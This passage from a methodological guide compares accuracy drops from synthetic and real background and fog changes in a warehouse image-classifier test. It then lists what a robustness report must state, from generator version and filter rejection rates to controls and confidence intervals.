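| Placebo to cold-store background | 930 | 68 | 31 | 4.0 | 1.9 to 6.1 |
| Real: old warehouse to cold store | 150 | 14 | 7 | 4.7 | −1.3 to 10.6 |
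| Real: clear air to fog | 150 | 19 | 5 | 9.3 | 3.1 to 15.6 |

Neither change meets the managers' condition. The new background seems to account for a drop of about 4 points, and the editing for roughly another 2. The real drop of 4.7 points is close to this, but with only 150 loads it is also consistent with no drop (mid-p value 0.13).

Real fog lowered accuracy by almost twice as much as synthetic fog. The gap of 4.3 points has a standard error of 3.3, so it may be due to chance. It could also be real, because fog in a cold store can be patchy and can leave moisture on the lens, and the formula doesn't include these effects. More synthetic images wouldn't settle the question. Photographing about 650 loads both in clear air and in fog would narrow the interval for the real drop to about 3 points either side.

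The two synthetic tests also never combined fog with the new background. In the real photographs, both changes together reduced correct answers from 137 to 116, a drop of 14 points. The tester should also run the fog program on the edited images. The company should not rely on the classifier in fog yet.

### What a report must state

Readers need enough detail to repeat the test and judge how much of the drop may come from the method. The examples are from the warehouse test.

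- Axis: which property the tester changed, and what else may have changed with it. The pasted loads keep the old warehouse's lighting, for example.
- Severity: the settings, and how they compare with real conditions. For the fog, this means the three values of $\beta$ and the contrast measured on the board.
- Generator and version: the model, its settings, the prompts and the date. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page gives a dated version name, gpt-image-2.5-flare-2026-09-08, which is more useful than "GPT-Image". For a program or a 3D engine, the equivalent is the code version, along with the image size and file format.
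- Filters and rejection rate: the rule for discarding images, how many it removed, and what people found when they checked samples of both the accepted and rejected images. The warehouse filter removed 270 of 1,200 photographs.
- Controls: the accuracy on each control set, with the raw drop and the corrected drop side by side (5.9 and 4.0 points for the background).
- Selection rule: whether any model's errors influenced which images went into the test. In the warehouse test, every photograph whose two edits passed the filter counted.
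- Counts and uncertainty: how many photographs and edits there were, how many answers changed in each direction, the confidence interval, and the unit that the tester treated as independent.
- Real-image check: how many real images there were, how they differed from the originals, and the drop on them with its interval, including any disagreement with the synthetic result. If there was no such check, the report should say so.
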